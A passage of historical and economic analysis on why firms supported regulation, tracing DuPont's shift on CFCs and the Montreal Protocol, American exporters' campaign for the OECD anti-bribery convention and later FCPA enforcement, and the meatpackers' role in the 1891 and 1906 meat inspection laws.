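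The announcement didn't commit DuPont to stopping soon. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas (1988) described an orderly transition by the turn of the century and urged all countries to ratify the Protocol and then consider tightening it. But DuPont had now gone well beyond the treaty, which still allowed half of the old production. Most companies that used CFCs considered the Protocol a reasonable compromise, and some that had been DuPont's political allies for more than a decade worried about servicing billions of dollars' worth of existing equipment.

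Environmentalists and government officials praised the company, but its competitors were less impressed. Mike Harris of ICI said it had been "quite clear" for some time that these CFCs would eventually disappear. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs had argued internally that if the company didn't announce its withdrawal first, another producer would and get most of the credit.

### Science, fear, profit and patents

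INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, still asks students why the company took nearly two decades to act. DuPont says it followed the science. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont executive, told Congress that in the week of the decision nobody had discussed how it would affect the company's finances. *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* (2007) repeated to a House committee that DuPont had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" on the scientific consensus.

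The timing supports this account. DuPont changed its position after its own scientists ran the models in 1986, and again within days of the panel's report. But other companies had access to the same science and moved later or less far. Sources also disagree about how strong the evidence was. Maxwell and Briscoe write that aircraft measurements over Antarctica in 1987 had definitively linked chlorine to the ozone hole. If so, Heckert's letter of 4 March was already out of date when he signed it, and DuPont was slow to keep its promise. Falkner considers that even the panel's report fell short of conclusive evidence and didn't require any particular policy. In that case, DuPont could have insisted on the existing treaty but chose not to, so science alone can't explain the decision.

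Fear of American regulation fits the dates better. DuPont had known about several substitutes since the late 1970s but shelved its research while the threat of regulation was low. It supported a treaty only when its environmental manager thought that strict domestic controls were coming. The change came just after a new regulatory threat, not a new product, which is what we would expect if the motive was insurance. Fear of regulation also partly explains what DuPont did in 1988, because its officials recognised that the panel's findings would soon lead governments to bring the deadlines forward.

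Profit explains which rule DuPont wanted better than it explains when DuPont wanted one. Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, said openly that there was "tremendous market potential", since $3 billion of CFCs were sold worldwide and regulators were about to remove 70 percent of that. Dialogue Earth quotes the head of the division speaking in 1988 of "a billion-pound market". Bedsole may have been right about one week's meetings, but the division had been thinking about the money for some time.

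Maxwell and Briscoe believe the treaty could turn a marginal business into a lucrative one. Falkner is more doubtful. He points out that producers had fought regulation for over a decade, faced high costs in switching and lost a profitable niche, so he sees the treaty as their second-best outcome. They disagree about whether DuPont would have preferred a worldwide ban to no regulation at all. DuPont made no effort to obtain a ban in the early 1980s, when nobody was threatening it with one, which suggests that it would not have. This evidence isn't decisive, because no government would have listened while the National Academy was predicting an ozone loss of only 2 to 4 percent. It seems clear that once some regulation looked certain, DuPont preferred a treaty that applied to everyone and left time to develop substitutes.

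CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the prospect of a bigger Freon division is unlikely to have driven the whole company. The small share also meant that the board could give up CFCs without much financial harm. A firm that made nothing else would have found the evidence against CFCs much harder to accept.

Some observers have attributed the industry's support for the Protocol to patents. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the industry backed it because CFCs were no longer under patent and companies could now market "new, more profitable compounds". DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the decision. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the original patents had run out decades before 1986, which supports their account. Expiry helps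 to explain why CFCs earned so little, and the chance of new patents made substitutes more appealing, but neither explains the timing of DuPont's decision. Some sceptics went further and claimed that the producers had invented the ozone problem to sell replacements. For that to be true, DuPont would have had to spend years and a great deal of money attacking its own invention.

### From half to nothing

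The Montreal Protocol left governments dependent on the companies they were regulating. Governments could set a deadline, but only the chemical firms and their customers knew how quickly anyone could replace CFCs, and no government seriously considered doing the research itself. Falkner calls this "technological power", and it gave weight to a company's announcement that it could do without a product, because opponents could no longer say a phase-out was impossible.

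DuPont's announcement in 1988 had this effect in Washington. In Europe, Hoechst, the largest German producer, accepted an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and set a 1995 deadline in April 1989. The German government then pressed the rest of the European Community to move faster. In 1989 a UNEP panel that included industry experts reported that the world could cut its use of the controlled CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. Meanwhile, producers had pooled their safety testing of the new chemicals but competed hard to be first to sell them.

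In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000. The European Community had asked for 1997, which Hoechst was ready to accept. The United States and Japan held out for 2000, and DuPont doubted that 1997 was feasible. DuPont had twice led the industry, but it was now more cautious because its interest lay in a phase-out timed to suit its new products. The agreement also favored DuPont on technology. Developing countries got a fund to help them pay for the change, but they did not get compulsory licensing, which would have obliged DuPont and its competitors to share their processes.

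The timetable soon shortened again. In 1991 DuPont's executives, citing new measurements over the Arctic, encouraged the EPA to speed up, and President George H. W. Bush brought the American deadline forward to the end of 1995. The treaty's next revision, at Copenhagen in 1992, set a 1996 deadline for most CFCs. DuPont planned to stop in 1994, but American carmakers had 140 million cars on the road with air conditioners that needed CFCs for servicing. They lobbied for more time, and the government asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

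That request makes the 1975 pledge harder to judge. DuPont was still making CFCs seven years after it accepted that production should end, and environmental groups condemned it for that. An abrupt stop in 1988 would have cut off customers who had no replacement, and other producers could have made up much of the lost supply. But the company had used the pledge to argue for delay, and then for thirteen years it alone decided whether the evidence was good enough. Congress could have checked a pledge that named an independent panel and a threshold for ozone loss.

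### Customers who left

Restricting the supply of a useful chemical raises its price, so the companies still allowed to make CFCs could expect to earn more per kilogram. DuPont had supported the restrictions, but it couldn't control who received this extra money, and Congress took part of it with a windfall profits tax.

DuPont also lost an argument over HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone. It hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with them, but environmental groups wanted them banned as well. DuPont told Congress in 1990 that HCFCs were essential for the transition, and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage companies from investing in them. Two years earlier, the company had been content to let regulation decide the future of CFCs. Congress limited HCFCs anyway, and provided for an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely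 used. The treaty was less strict. The London meeting set only a voluntary phase-out date, and at Copenhagen the American chemical and refrigeration industries helped secure exemptions that lasted until 2030.

DuPont's biggest disappointment came from its customers in electronics manufacturing, who used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. CFC-113 was the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Finding a chemical replacement looked especially difficult, and the American military required contractors to use CFC solvents, so DuPont expected the manufacturers to wait for one. Instead, the telephone company AT&T worked with a smaller firm, Petroferm, on a cleaner derived from natural products. Other companies turned to water-based cleaning or changed their production so that the boards didn't need cleaning. The environmental manager of one electronics firm said it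 had decided that "we would be better off moving at our own pace". World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

European aerosol makers also stopped using fluorocarbons. They first considered HCFC-22, but when Johnson Wax and others began to advertise "ozone friendly" sprays, the whole industry switched to hydrocarbons. In Germany, Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt refrigerator factory to build models cooled by hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 percent of the German household market, a serious setback for Hoechst, which had invested in HFCs.

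The chemical companies did better where they had close ties with the manufacturers they supplied. Commercial refrigeration, the largest part of the cooling market, relied on HCFCs and HFCs, and carmakers chose HFC-134a for air conditioning. Safety rules kept hydrocarbon refrigerators out of the United States. But Andersen and colleagues calculate that by 2017 only 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had moved to other fluorinated chemicals. In the rest, users had adopted different technologies, contained the chemicals they used or done without. The figure covers more than CFCs, and it includes the spray cans that DuPont had largely written off, but it suggests that a ban could destroy much of the old market without creating a new one.

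A firm with an advantage motive therefore takes a larger risk than the simple calculation implies. DuPont could be confident that a ban would stop people from buying CFCs, but not that they would buy from DuPont instead.

### The next two generations of chemicals

By 2007 DuPont had reversed its position on HCFCs. McFarland told the House committee that both rich and developing countries should phase them out faster, because alternatives now existed for virtually every use. He also proposed a cap on the HFCs that contribute most to global warming. HFCs contain no chlorine, so they had been the industry's long-term answer to the ozone problem, but many trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

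In February 2006 DuPont had announced that it had found replacements for HFC-134a in car air conditioners, with about 3 percent of its warming effect. The European Union had already decided to phase out HFC-134a in new car models from 2011. McFarland openly acknowledged the connection, saying that the company meant "to do well for our shareholders and the environment simultaneously". In this case, DuPont's support for a rule did closely follow a new product, as we would expect if it were seeking a commercial advantage. In 1990, when it had money invested in HCFCs and less to offer in their place, it had told Congress that regulating them would be a mistake.

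Governments extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which requires countries to reduce HFC production and use in stages. DuPont (2022) supported ratification in a position statement. Its stake had changed by then because it had spun off its fluorochemicals business in 2015 as a separate company, Chemours. The statement describes DuPont's investment in removing HFCs from its own foam insulation and mentions that the company still uses a small stock of CFCs, as the treaty allows, to make one of its products.

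## A law that foreign rivals did not face: American exporters and the bribery convention

DuPont wanted a treaty on CFCs partly because an American law would not have bound its European competitors, but it also had substitutes to sell. American exporters who asked for a treaty against bribery had no such product to sell. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 made it a crime for them to bribe foreign officials, while their competitors in Germany, France and elsewhere could do so legally and deduct the bribes from their taxable profits. That makes these exporters the companies most likely to have wanted a rule purely for parity.

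### How one country came to ban foreign bribes

The Act grew out of Watergate. Investigators looking into illegal corporate gifts to President Nixon's campaign found secret payments abroad, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, offered an amnesty to companies that disclosed such payments. More than 400 did (Brewster, *Enforcing the FCPA*, 2017). The aircraft maker Lockheed, which had recently received a $250 million government loan to avoid bankruptcy, had paid over $100 million to officials, including the prime minister of Japan and Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands.

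Senators agreed that bribery was wrong, but in the hearings they worried more about the Cold War. News of American bribes had brought down friendly governments and seemed to confirm what communists said about capitalism. German bribes did not embarrass the United States this way, so Congress saw no reason to wait for other countries. In a 1976 report, senators called for international negotiations but said American action should not depend on them.

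The Act forbids American companies and citizens, and foreign companies with securities registered on American exchanges, from giving a foreign official anything of value to win business. Companies on those exchanges must also keep accurate accounts, which makes it harder to hide a fund for bribes. *Easier Done Than Said* (Gutterman, 2012) lists criminal penalties of up to $2 million in fines for a firm, and up to $100,000 in fines and five years in prison for an individual.

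About half the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, let their companies deduct foreign bribes from taxable income. At a tax rate of 50 percent, a $10 million bribe would cost the company $5 million, and other taxpayers would cover the rest. Some governments also had embassy staff help companies work out whom to pay.

Gutterman describes bribery as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does best by bribing, although all might gain if none did. Suppose two equally good firms bid for a power station that will earn the winner $40 million, and the official awarding the contract wants $10 million from the winner. If neither firm bribes, each has an even chance of winning, worth $20 million. If only one is willing to pay, it wins and keeps $30 million. If both are willing, each has an even chance of keeping $30 million,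 worth $15 million. So each firm does better by bribing, whatever the other does, even though an effective ban on both would leave each $5 million better off on average.

The FCPA left the American bidder in this example with nothing and its German competitor with $30 million. Repeal would have been worth $15 million to the American firm, and a treaty that both countries enforced would have been worth $20 million. The American firm would therefore rather have both firms bound than neither, unlike the firms in the example where all three would rather be careless. But Congress could repeal the Act by itself, while a treaty needed the consent of governments whose exporters would lose from it. If repeal had been certain to succeed, holding out for a treaty would have been worthwhile only if the American firm thought the chance of getting one was above three in four. A firm that won contracts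 mainly by paying bribes would have preferred repeal however likely a treaty was.

### How much business the Act cost

In March 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, published *Impact of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act on U.S. Business*, a survey of 250 companies. GAO picked the companies at random from the Fortune 1000 list of large industrial firms, according to FCPA Professor's *The 1981 GAO Report* (2010). More than 30 percent of the respondents that did business abroad said the act's anti-bribery provisions were one reason American companies had lost foreign business.

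Even so, the survey is weak evidence of lost sales. Every respondent stood to gain from a weaker law, and none took any risk by blaming the Act for a contract it might have lost on price. A losing bidder rarely knows why it lost, especially if the winner paid a secret bribe. The question also concerned American companies in general, so a firm could answer yes after hearing about another company's lost sale. And the percentage of firms that answered yes doesn't measure how much money they lost. The survey does show that the grievance was widespread, and that most companies with foreign business did not share it or did not think it worth mentioning. A larger group, about 55 percent of respondents, made a separate complaint that the accounting rules cost more than they were worth. A press report that Gutterman cites conflated the two complaints.

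The survey was probably commissioned before Reagan took office, although Brewster writes that his administration commissioned it soon afterwards. Ferrara (1981), the SEC's general counsel, was already commenting on a draft three days after the inauguration. The complaints therefore began under President Carter, who had signed the Act. In 1979 one of Carter's White House task forces drafted a report estimating that the Act cost $1 billion a year in lost trade, though officials at the SEC and the Justice Department said much of the draft reflected lobbying by businessmen.

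*Forbidden Payment* provides better evidence because it examines what American companies did rather than what they thought. On four measures, their activity in countries where bribery was common fell sharply after 1977. The study concludes that the Act weakened American firms' competitive position without doing much to reduce bribery. Their competitors seem to have kept paying bribes, as we would expect from the two-bidder example.

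This finding is hard to reconcile with how rarely the Act was enforced. In its first five years the Justice Department prosecuted one company for overseas bribery, and the fine was $50,000. Brewster thinks the cost to American business was moderate at most for the first two decades. Executives may have been unwilling to risk five years in prison, even when prosecution was rare. Other changes in those countries could also have driven some of the Americans out, so the size of the loss remains uncertain.

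### Why business could not get repeal

Most lobbyists asked Congress to amend the Act, and few asked it outright to make bribery legal again. The most important amendments were in a bill that Senator John Chafee introduced in 1981. The Act forbade a company to pay an agent if it had "reason to know" that the agent would pass on a bribe. Chafee wanted to drop that phrase, loosen the accounting rules and remove the SEC from enforcement. Senator William Proxmire, the Act's author, called the bill "a slug through the heart of the FCPA". Harold Williams, a former chairman of the SEC, said he would rather see Congress repeal the bribery provisions than leave them in place with no force.

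The bill, reproduced in *Appendix II* (1982), also declared that a solution to corrupt payments "demands an international approach" and urged the president to seek agreements. By backing it, companies could therefore seek relief from the law and a treaty at the same time. They had argued since the late 1970s that a ban by one country was foolish and that only a treaty would work. A company that supported the Chafee bill and made this argument may have sincerely wanted foreign rivals to face the same rules, or may have just wanted a respectable reason to get rid of the law.

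The National Association of Manufacturers sent an executive of Ingersoll-Rand, a maker of industrial machinery, to testify for the bill. He asked Congress to let the president suspend the ban on bribery altogether. The Senate passed the bill in November 1981, but House committees blocked it for years. Congress amended the Act in 1988, in a few pages of a huge trade law. Companies now broke the law only if they knew about a bribe, but deliberate ignorance counted as knowledge, and the SEC kept its powers. Congress also told the president to negotiate a treaty at the OECD.

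These powerful groups got little in a decade of trying, despite a sympathetic president and a record trade deficit. Gutterman's explanation is that Watergate had made Americans so sensitive to corruption that no politician could openly defend foreign bribery. Legislators might have been willing to weaken the ban, but they would have had to give reasons in public. Fritz Heimann, who chaired the American branch of the campaign group Transparency International, told her that no congressman wanted an opponent to say he had voted for bribery. The 1979 task force fits her account, since it dropped its plan to gut the Act after someone leaked the draft and critics attacked it.

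Brewster replies that a norm alone could not have kept such a costly law in force. In her view, the Act survived because presidents kept its cost to business low. The Reagan and first Bush administrations gave prosecutors few resources, and prosecutors brought few cases and settled them on lenient terms. Business therefore had less reason to keep fighting the Act.

The two accounts conflict less than Brewster suggests, because Gutterman explains why Congress kept the ban and Brewster explains why almost nobody enforced it. A president could withhold money from prosecutors without publicly defending bribery. Gutterman's account is more useful for understanding what business did next. By 1988 the companies had learned that they could not escape the rule, and she treats their later support for a treaty as a rational response to that defeat. Parity with foreign rivals was the remaining option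 for most of them after they failed to get the Act weakened.

In 1992 General Electric (GE) agreed to pay $68.5 million to settle charges that it had paid $11 million in bribes to sell aircraft engines to the Israeli government. The contract brought in much more, $300 million, but Jack Welch, the chief executive, reportedly decided to treat corruption like a defect in an engine and set up internal systems to prevent it. GE had given up bribery and wanted its competitors to do the same. Brewster reports that GE, Boeing and the drug company Merck wanted stricter enforcement inside the United States as well as abroad. A firm that had stopped bribing could lose contracts to American competitors that hadn't, so it had reason to ask for stricter enforcement at home. A firm that only wanted to be rid of a burden would not have asked for this.

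### Twenty years in search of a treaty

The American government had been seeking an agreement since before the Act existed. At the United Nations in the 1970s, a draft against "illicit payments" ran into Cold War politics and a dispute over whether the term covered every payment to South Africa's apartheid government. OECD members adopted a general principle against bribery in 1976 but did not act on it. The International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide business association, called in a report for companies to regulate themselves, but this changed little. In the Tokyo Round of trade talks, other countries said that corruption was not a trade matter. Later efforts at the World Trade Organization stalled because other governments wanted better access to the American market in return, and the United States would not make trade concessions for a rule that it thought everyone should accept anyway.

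Many of these governments did not think the American proposal would create parity. Swedish diplomats told a World Bank official that the United States could forbid bribes because the White House and American embassies put so much pressure on foreign governments to buy American. A French official told him that French arms companies had to bribe to compete with heavily subsidized American firms. If they were right, a ban on bribery would have taken away the Europeans' method of winning contracts and left the Americans with theirs. An American firm could sincerely want equal rules and still gain an advantage over its rivals under them.

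European attitudes changed in the 1990s for reasons that had little to do with American exporters. Economists had once thought that bribes might help trade by getting round bad officials, but research now showed how much corruption harmed poor countries. In 1996 the World Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, spoke of "the cancer of corruption". Scandals at home made it awkward for politicians in France, Germany and Britain to defend bribery abroad. GE and other American companies supported Transparency International and worked through the International Chamber of Commerce, which pressed governments to accept a treaty. Even so, OECD members did not recommend ending tax deductions for bribes until 1996.

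The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention opened for signature in December 1997. Each member had to make foreign bribery a crime and help the others gather evidence. The treaty would take effect only once five of the ten largest exporting countries, with at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports, had ratified it. So no major exporting country had to give up bribery alone, as the United States had done in 1977. The Convention came into force in February 1999.

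In May 1998 the heads of 35 large companies wrote to urge the Senate to ratify the treaty quickly, warning that less committed countries might use American delay to undermine it. The companies included GE, Boeing, Merck, DuPont and Ingersoll-Rand. An Ingersoll-Rand executive had asked Congress 17 years earlier to let the president suspend the ban. The National Association of Manufacturers also supported the treaty.

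### American prosecutors and foreign companies

Brewster compares the Act's first twenty years with the next twenty, counting cases that either the Justice Department or the SEC brought.

| | 1977–1996 | 1997–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 428 |
| Average of the ten largest penalties | Under $10 million | $484 million |
| Largest penalty | $68.5 million (GE, 1992) | $800 million (Siemens, 2008) |

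Inflation explains very little of the difference. In 2016 dollars, the tenth-largest penalty of the later period, paid by the French company Technip, is more than double the ten earlier ones combined. Foreign companies paid seven of the ten largest penalties after 1997 and almost none of the largest before. Commentators disagree about whether two more foreign settlements from late 2016 belong on the list.

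Brewster credits the treaty with making it easier to prosecute foreign companies for bribery. American prosecutors had long been able to charge foreign companies listed in New York, but foreign governments resented such cases and withheld evidence. Once those governments had agreed that bribery was a crime, they stopped protecting their companies and began to help. Prosecutors could then pursue American firms without causing them to lose contracts to foreign rivals, so American business no longer had the same reason to object.

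The timing mostly supports Brewster, with two complications. The first is that the number of cases did not jump until 2001 and peaked at 56 in 2010. Brewster attributes part of that growth to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a law against corporate fraud that led more companies to report their own offences, but the agencies began adding staff and opening investigations in 1997, well before it passed. The second is that SEC officials were already predicting more bribery cases in March 1997, nine months before the treaty opened for signature. Either they expected the treaty to succeed or the Clinton administration had already decided to enforce the bribery law for its own reasons.

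The companies that had asked for the treaty got only part of what they wanted. They had hoped that each member country would prosecute its own citizens and companies for foreign bribery. By Brewster's count, well over half of the members had never done so as of 2014. Germany, Switzerland and Britain had begun to bring cases regularly by 2017, but most members still did little or nothing. American exporters got most of their parity with foreign competitors from their own government, which fined those competitors. But it could fine only those with some American connection, such as a stock exchange listing or a bribe that passed through an American bank.

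The US Chamber of Commerce published proposals in 2010 to weaken the Act considerably, 12 years after the other large business groups had celebrated the treaty. Some American firms had evidently wanted relief from the law more than they had wanted foreign rivals to face similar rules.

### The pause of 2025

Because the arrangement relied so heavily on one country's prosecutors, a presidential order could change it. In February 2025 President Trump paused most enforcement of the Act for 180 days. According to the winter edition of Mondaq's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), he told the Attorney General to write guidelines prioritizing, among other things, "American economic competitiveness with respect to other nations".

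Exporters had used the same argument in 1977, when their rivals could bribe legally. By 2025 those rivals' governments had outlawed bribery, and foreign companies had paid most of the largest American penalties in the two decades that Brewster studied. A pause in enforcement therefore spared foreign companies too. It is also hard to reconcile with the Convention, which requires that enforcement "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest". The United States had spent twenty years persuading other governments to accept that principle.

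The Justice Department ended the pause on 9 June 2025 with new guidelines. These told prosecutors to concentrate on bribes that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or harmed identifiable American companies, and on serious misconduct in general. The priority on harm to American companies partly answers the exporters' old complaint, since it covers honest American bidders that lose to a bribe. But prosecutors who follow it will pay less attention to an American company that wins by bribery when no other American company has bid. In that respect the guidelines use the Act to give American firms an advantage, whereas the prosecutors Brewster describes had tried to treat American and foreign firms alike. Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general who issued the guidelines, said in December 2025 that the department would fight corruption that harmed American interests whatever the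 offender's nationality.

The department closed some investigations and continued others. In 2025 it took action against three companies, one by indictment, and the SEC brought no new cases. In March 2026 the department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device maker that had reported its own bribes, though Balt had to give up $1.2 million in profits. In July it reached a settlement of more than $10 million with Scoular, an American company whose customs brokers had bribed Mexican officials. McBride notes in *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* that the Scoular case was the only corporate case dated 2026 on the department's list, which it had last updated that month. Brewster counted at least twenty cases a year up to 2016, although her figure includes SEC cases and cases against individuals.

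Lawyers who advise exporters have not told them to relax. One of them, McBride, points out that the law remains in force and that prosecutors still charge individuals. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) lists two former executives who pleaded guilty that month, one over bribes in Latin America and the other over more than $14 million paid to a Brazilian tax official. Employees still have reason to fear prosecution if they pay bribes, but an exporter that refuses to pay has less reason than before to expect American prosecutors to pursue a competitor that pays.

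Other governments had left most of the enforcement to the United States, and it is unclear whether they will now take over. Nephew (2026), in *A Year Later*, argues that the pause and staff cuts weakened American leadership against corruption. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European countries mean to uphold the rules even without the United States. The steps so far have been modest. The European Union adopted a new anti-corruption directive in 2026, and Britain's Serious Fraud Office made its first deferred prosecution agreement in several years. Under such an agreement, a company avoids trial if it meets set conditions. In October Brazil reached a settlement with a Swiss security-printing company.

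In November 2026 the Justice Department announced its first case under a different law, the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act of 2023, which punishes foreign officials who demand or accept bribes. The defendant, a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta, allegedly took cash from a Tennessee company in return for consulate appointments. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) notes that prosecutors have not publicly charged the company, perhaps because it cooperated or because the FCPA exempts small payments to speed up routine work. A law aimed at the official puts no exporter at a disadvantage, which was what American companies had complained about for twenty years. But this official lived in Georgia, where police could arrest her, and a minister who takes bribes in his own capital would be much harder to arrest.

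## Customers who stopped trusting a whole trade: the meatpackers of 1906

American meatpackers twice lost customers who had come to distrust all American meat, first in Europe around 1880 and then at home and abroad in 1906. Congress responded each time with a federal inspection law, and the largest packers ended up supporting both. The exporters who asked for a bribery treaty wanted to bind their rivals. The packers also had some complaints about rivals, but they most needed an official stamp that would persuade people to buy their meat again.

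### A stamp for foreign buyers

Armour, Swift and Morris were small pork packers that grew large in the 1870s and 1880s by slaughtering animals in Chicago and sending the meat east in refrigerated railcars. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) reports that by the 1880s sales of this "dressed beef" rivalled those of locally slaughtered meat in New York and Boston. Local butchers said Chicago beef was unsafe, and ranchers said the "Beef Trust", as critics called the big packers, held down cattle prices. In 1889 butchers lobbied twenty state legislatures to require that meat from other states come from animals inspected while alive, which would have kept out beef that arrived already dressed.

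Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces both the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 and the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal antitrust law, to these complaints. The libertarian Mises Wiki's article *Meat packing* quotes him as finding "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time. But his later paper with Law cites research on the growing threat that tuberculosis in cattle posed to people, so the butchers may have been right about a health risk, even though they also had a commercial motive for raising it.

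The packers themselves wanted inspection because of trouble selling their meat in Europe. Between 1879 and 1881, Germany and other countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, a disease people catch from worms in undercooked pork. *Playing the Defense* (Newman 2024) reports that American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882, and to $59 million by 1889. Newman regards the bans as protection for European farmers, though he admits that the Chicago packers did sell infected pork.

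No packer could avoid the bans alone, because they applied to all American pork, whichever company packed it. A packer could hire its own inspectors, but a German official had no reason to trust a seller's certificate, and a careless rival could print an identical one. Brands were not enough either. Law and Libecap quote a congressman who explained why in 1885. He said that a buyer who doesn't notice a shoe's paper sole in the shop will discover it by wearing the shoe, but that only scientific inspection can detect many kinds of adulterated food. Toy makers faced much the same problem a century later.

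The packers still hesitated, because asking for inspection might look like admitting that their meat was bad. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed a voluntary scheme for exports that the packers would pay for. By 1890 they wanted taxpayers to pay. Under the 1891 law, taxpayers funded inspection of exports and optional inspection of meat sold across state lines. Philip Armour said he had no objection. Most countries lifted their bans, though Germany continued to protect its producers. Exports recovered to $114 million by 1900.

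The law also cost the packers money. When inspectors condemned a diseased animal, the packer took the loss, while smaller firms without inspectors could sell similar animals. Although the big packers had asked for the guarantee that inspection provided, they responded by secretly selling some of the condemned meat to Americans, until Congress introduced penalties in 1895.

### The novel and the investigators

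Upton Sinclair, a socialist, wrote *The Jungle* to expose how the Chicago packers treated their workers. When the book came out in February 1906, readers were more upset about the meat. President Theodore Roosevelt asked the Department of Agriculture to investigate, and its officials accused Sinclair of "willful and deliberate misrepresentations of fact". Roosevelt then sent two men from outside the department, Labor Commissioner Charles Neill and social reformer James Reynolds.

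*Conditions in Chicago Stock Yards* (Reynolds and Neill, 1906) described workers shovelling meat from filthy wooden floors and carting it in rotten boxes. Reynolds and Neill watched a freshly cleaned hog slide off its rail and part of the way into a men's privy. Two employees hung it up with the other carcasses without washing it. In two plants, workers were stripping the labels from old cans, in one case more than two years old, to put on new ones.

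The new labels would carry the government's name. Packers were already printing on their cans that the contents had been inspected under the 1891 law, with "Quality guaranteed" underneath. But the inspectors examined animals only at slaughter and didn't know what went into the cans afterwards, so a packer could sell bad meat under a label that buyers trusted.

Newman dismisses the two investigators as critics of business who told the president what he wanted to hear. Neither had experience of meatpacking, but they threw out most of the allegations they received because they could not verify them, and they judged the inspection after slaughter careful and conscientious. Roosevelt (1906) maintained in his *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to James Wolcott Wadsworth* that their findings did not significantly disagree with the department's. The department was hardly neutral, since its own inspectors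 worked in the plants.

It is difficult to say how far sales fell, because Newman writes that they sank but gives no figure for the home market. He blames *The Jungle* for a fall in exports from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914, but one novel probably didn't hold down exports for that long. By his own account, a growing population and a shortage of livestock were already raising American prices, which would have reduced exports anyway. James Wadsworth, a rancher who chaired the House Committee on Agriculture, called the book "most costly to my foreign trade". The packers were certainly frightened. In a letter printed in the Leavenworth Times' *House Meat Bill Is Declared Inadequate* (1906), Wadsworth told Roosevelt that they had "insisted" on a rigid inspection law because "their life depends upon it". He was their ally and wanted his bill to look tough, but he had little reason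 to invent the losses.

When Roosevelt sent the report to Congress on 4 June, he also warned that without a new law he would order the inspection labels removed from all canned meat. So the packers could not keep the old arrangement even if they defeated every bill.

### Fees, dates and judges

On 25 May the Senate had passed a bill by Albert Beveridge of Indiana. It required inspection of all meat for foreign or interstate trade, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary rules and made the packers pay for the inspectors. William Lorimer, a Chicago congressman on Wadsworth's committee, promised that the committee would never approve it, "not if Little Willie can help it". Lorimer and Wadsworth drafted a substitute with help from the packers and held hearings in June.

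Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co., speaking for the packers, told the committee that good inspection "from the hoof to the can" was to their advantage. He also complained that small firms without inspectors had "a tremendous advantage", because nobody condemned their animals. This parity argument was fair, since the big packers had borne the cost for fifteen years. Wilson was less keen on letting the Secretary of Agriculture judge what was sanitary. According to the Cry Wolf Project, he questioned the qualifications of any "outside talent" the Secretary might bring in.

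Wilson said the packers had no objection to any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". Roosevelt would have preferred the government to pay, but he feared that Congress would cut the money once the public lost interest, defeating the law. He therefore wanted a fee on each animal, which he said would never exceed 8 cents. The House committee chose public funding and agreed on $2 million, according to a Reuters report in the Evening Post's *Inspection of Meat* (1906). That sum equaled an 8-cent fee on 25 million animals and was less than 2 percent of the value of that year's meat exports.

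So the packers were resisting a small fee for something they said they badly needed. Every inspected firm would have paid it, so they could probably have passed much of it on to shoppers or ranchers. Ranchers certainly thought so. The Oregonian's *Who Shall Pay the Cost?* (1906) describes congressmen with livestock interests trying to make the packers bear the losses from condemned animals, while others tried to shift the burden to stockmen or the public.

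Reynolds and Neill had recommended a date on every label, but the committee left it out. Packers who wanted their customers back had good reason to ask for a stamp, which would help them sell every can they had. They also had good reason to fight a date, which would help shoppers avoid older cans, especially if their warehouses were full of old stock.

The committee also let packers challenge inspection decisions in court. Wadsworth defended this as protecting citizens' rights. Roosevelt thought it showed "a deliberate purpose to interfere with effective administration", because a judge would have to back up the Secretary's decisions. He told Wadsworth that the more closely he looked at the substitute, the worse he found it, and that he might not sign it. If he did, he would attach a memorandum listing its defects. This was a serious threat to the packers, who wanted the law mainly to reassure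 nervous customers.

On 19 June the House passed a revised version almost unanimously. The Morning Oregonian's *Meat Inspection Bill Is Passed* (1906) reported in its headlines that the House had adopted the president's ideas. Roosevelt seems to have got his way on the courts, but the packers kept public funding and avoided having to put dates on cans. The Senate gave in reluctantly, and Roosevelt signed the law on 30 June. Armour & Co. promised that nobody would give the law "heartier support".

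The law covered only companies that sold meat abroad or across state lines, as the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center notes. Butchers who slaughtered and sold within one state were exempt, which did not favor the big packers who competed with them. Roosevelt had asked for the same limit, and federal power over commerce was then generally understood not to reach trade within a single state.

### Who got the law they wanted?

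The traditional account is that an angry public and a determined president forced reform on the packers. It is based on the order of events and the investigators' findings, and it explains why Congress acted in June 1906 after leaving the 1891 inspection system alone for years. Packers and muckrakers were also not the only ones who wanted inspection. The Congressional Record (1906) lists a petition for it from Nebraska's stock growers, whose sales depended on demand for beef. But public anger doesn't explain why taxpayers paid for the inspectors.

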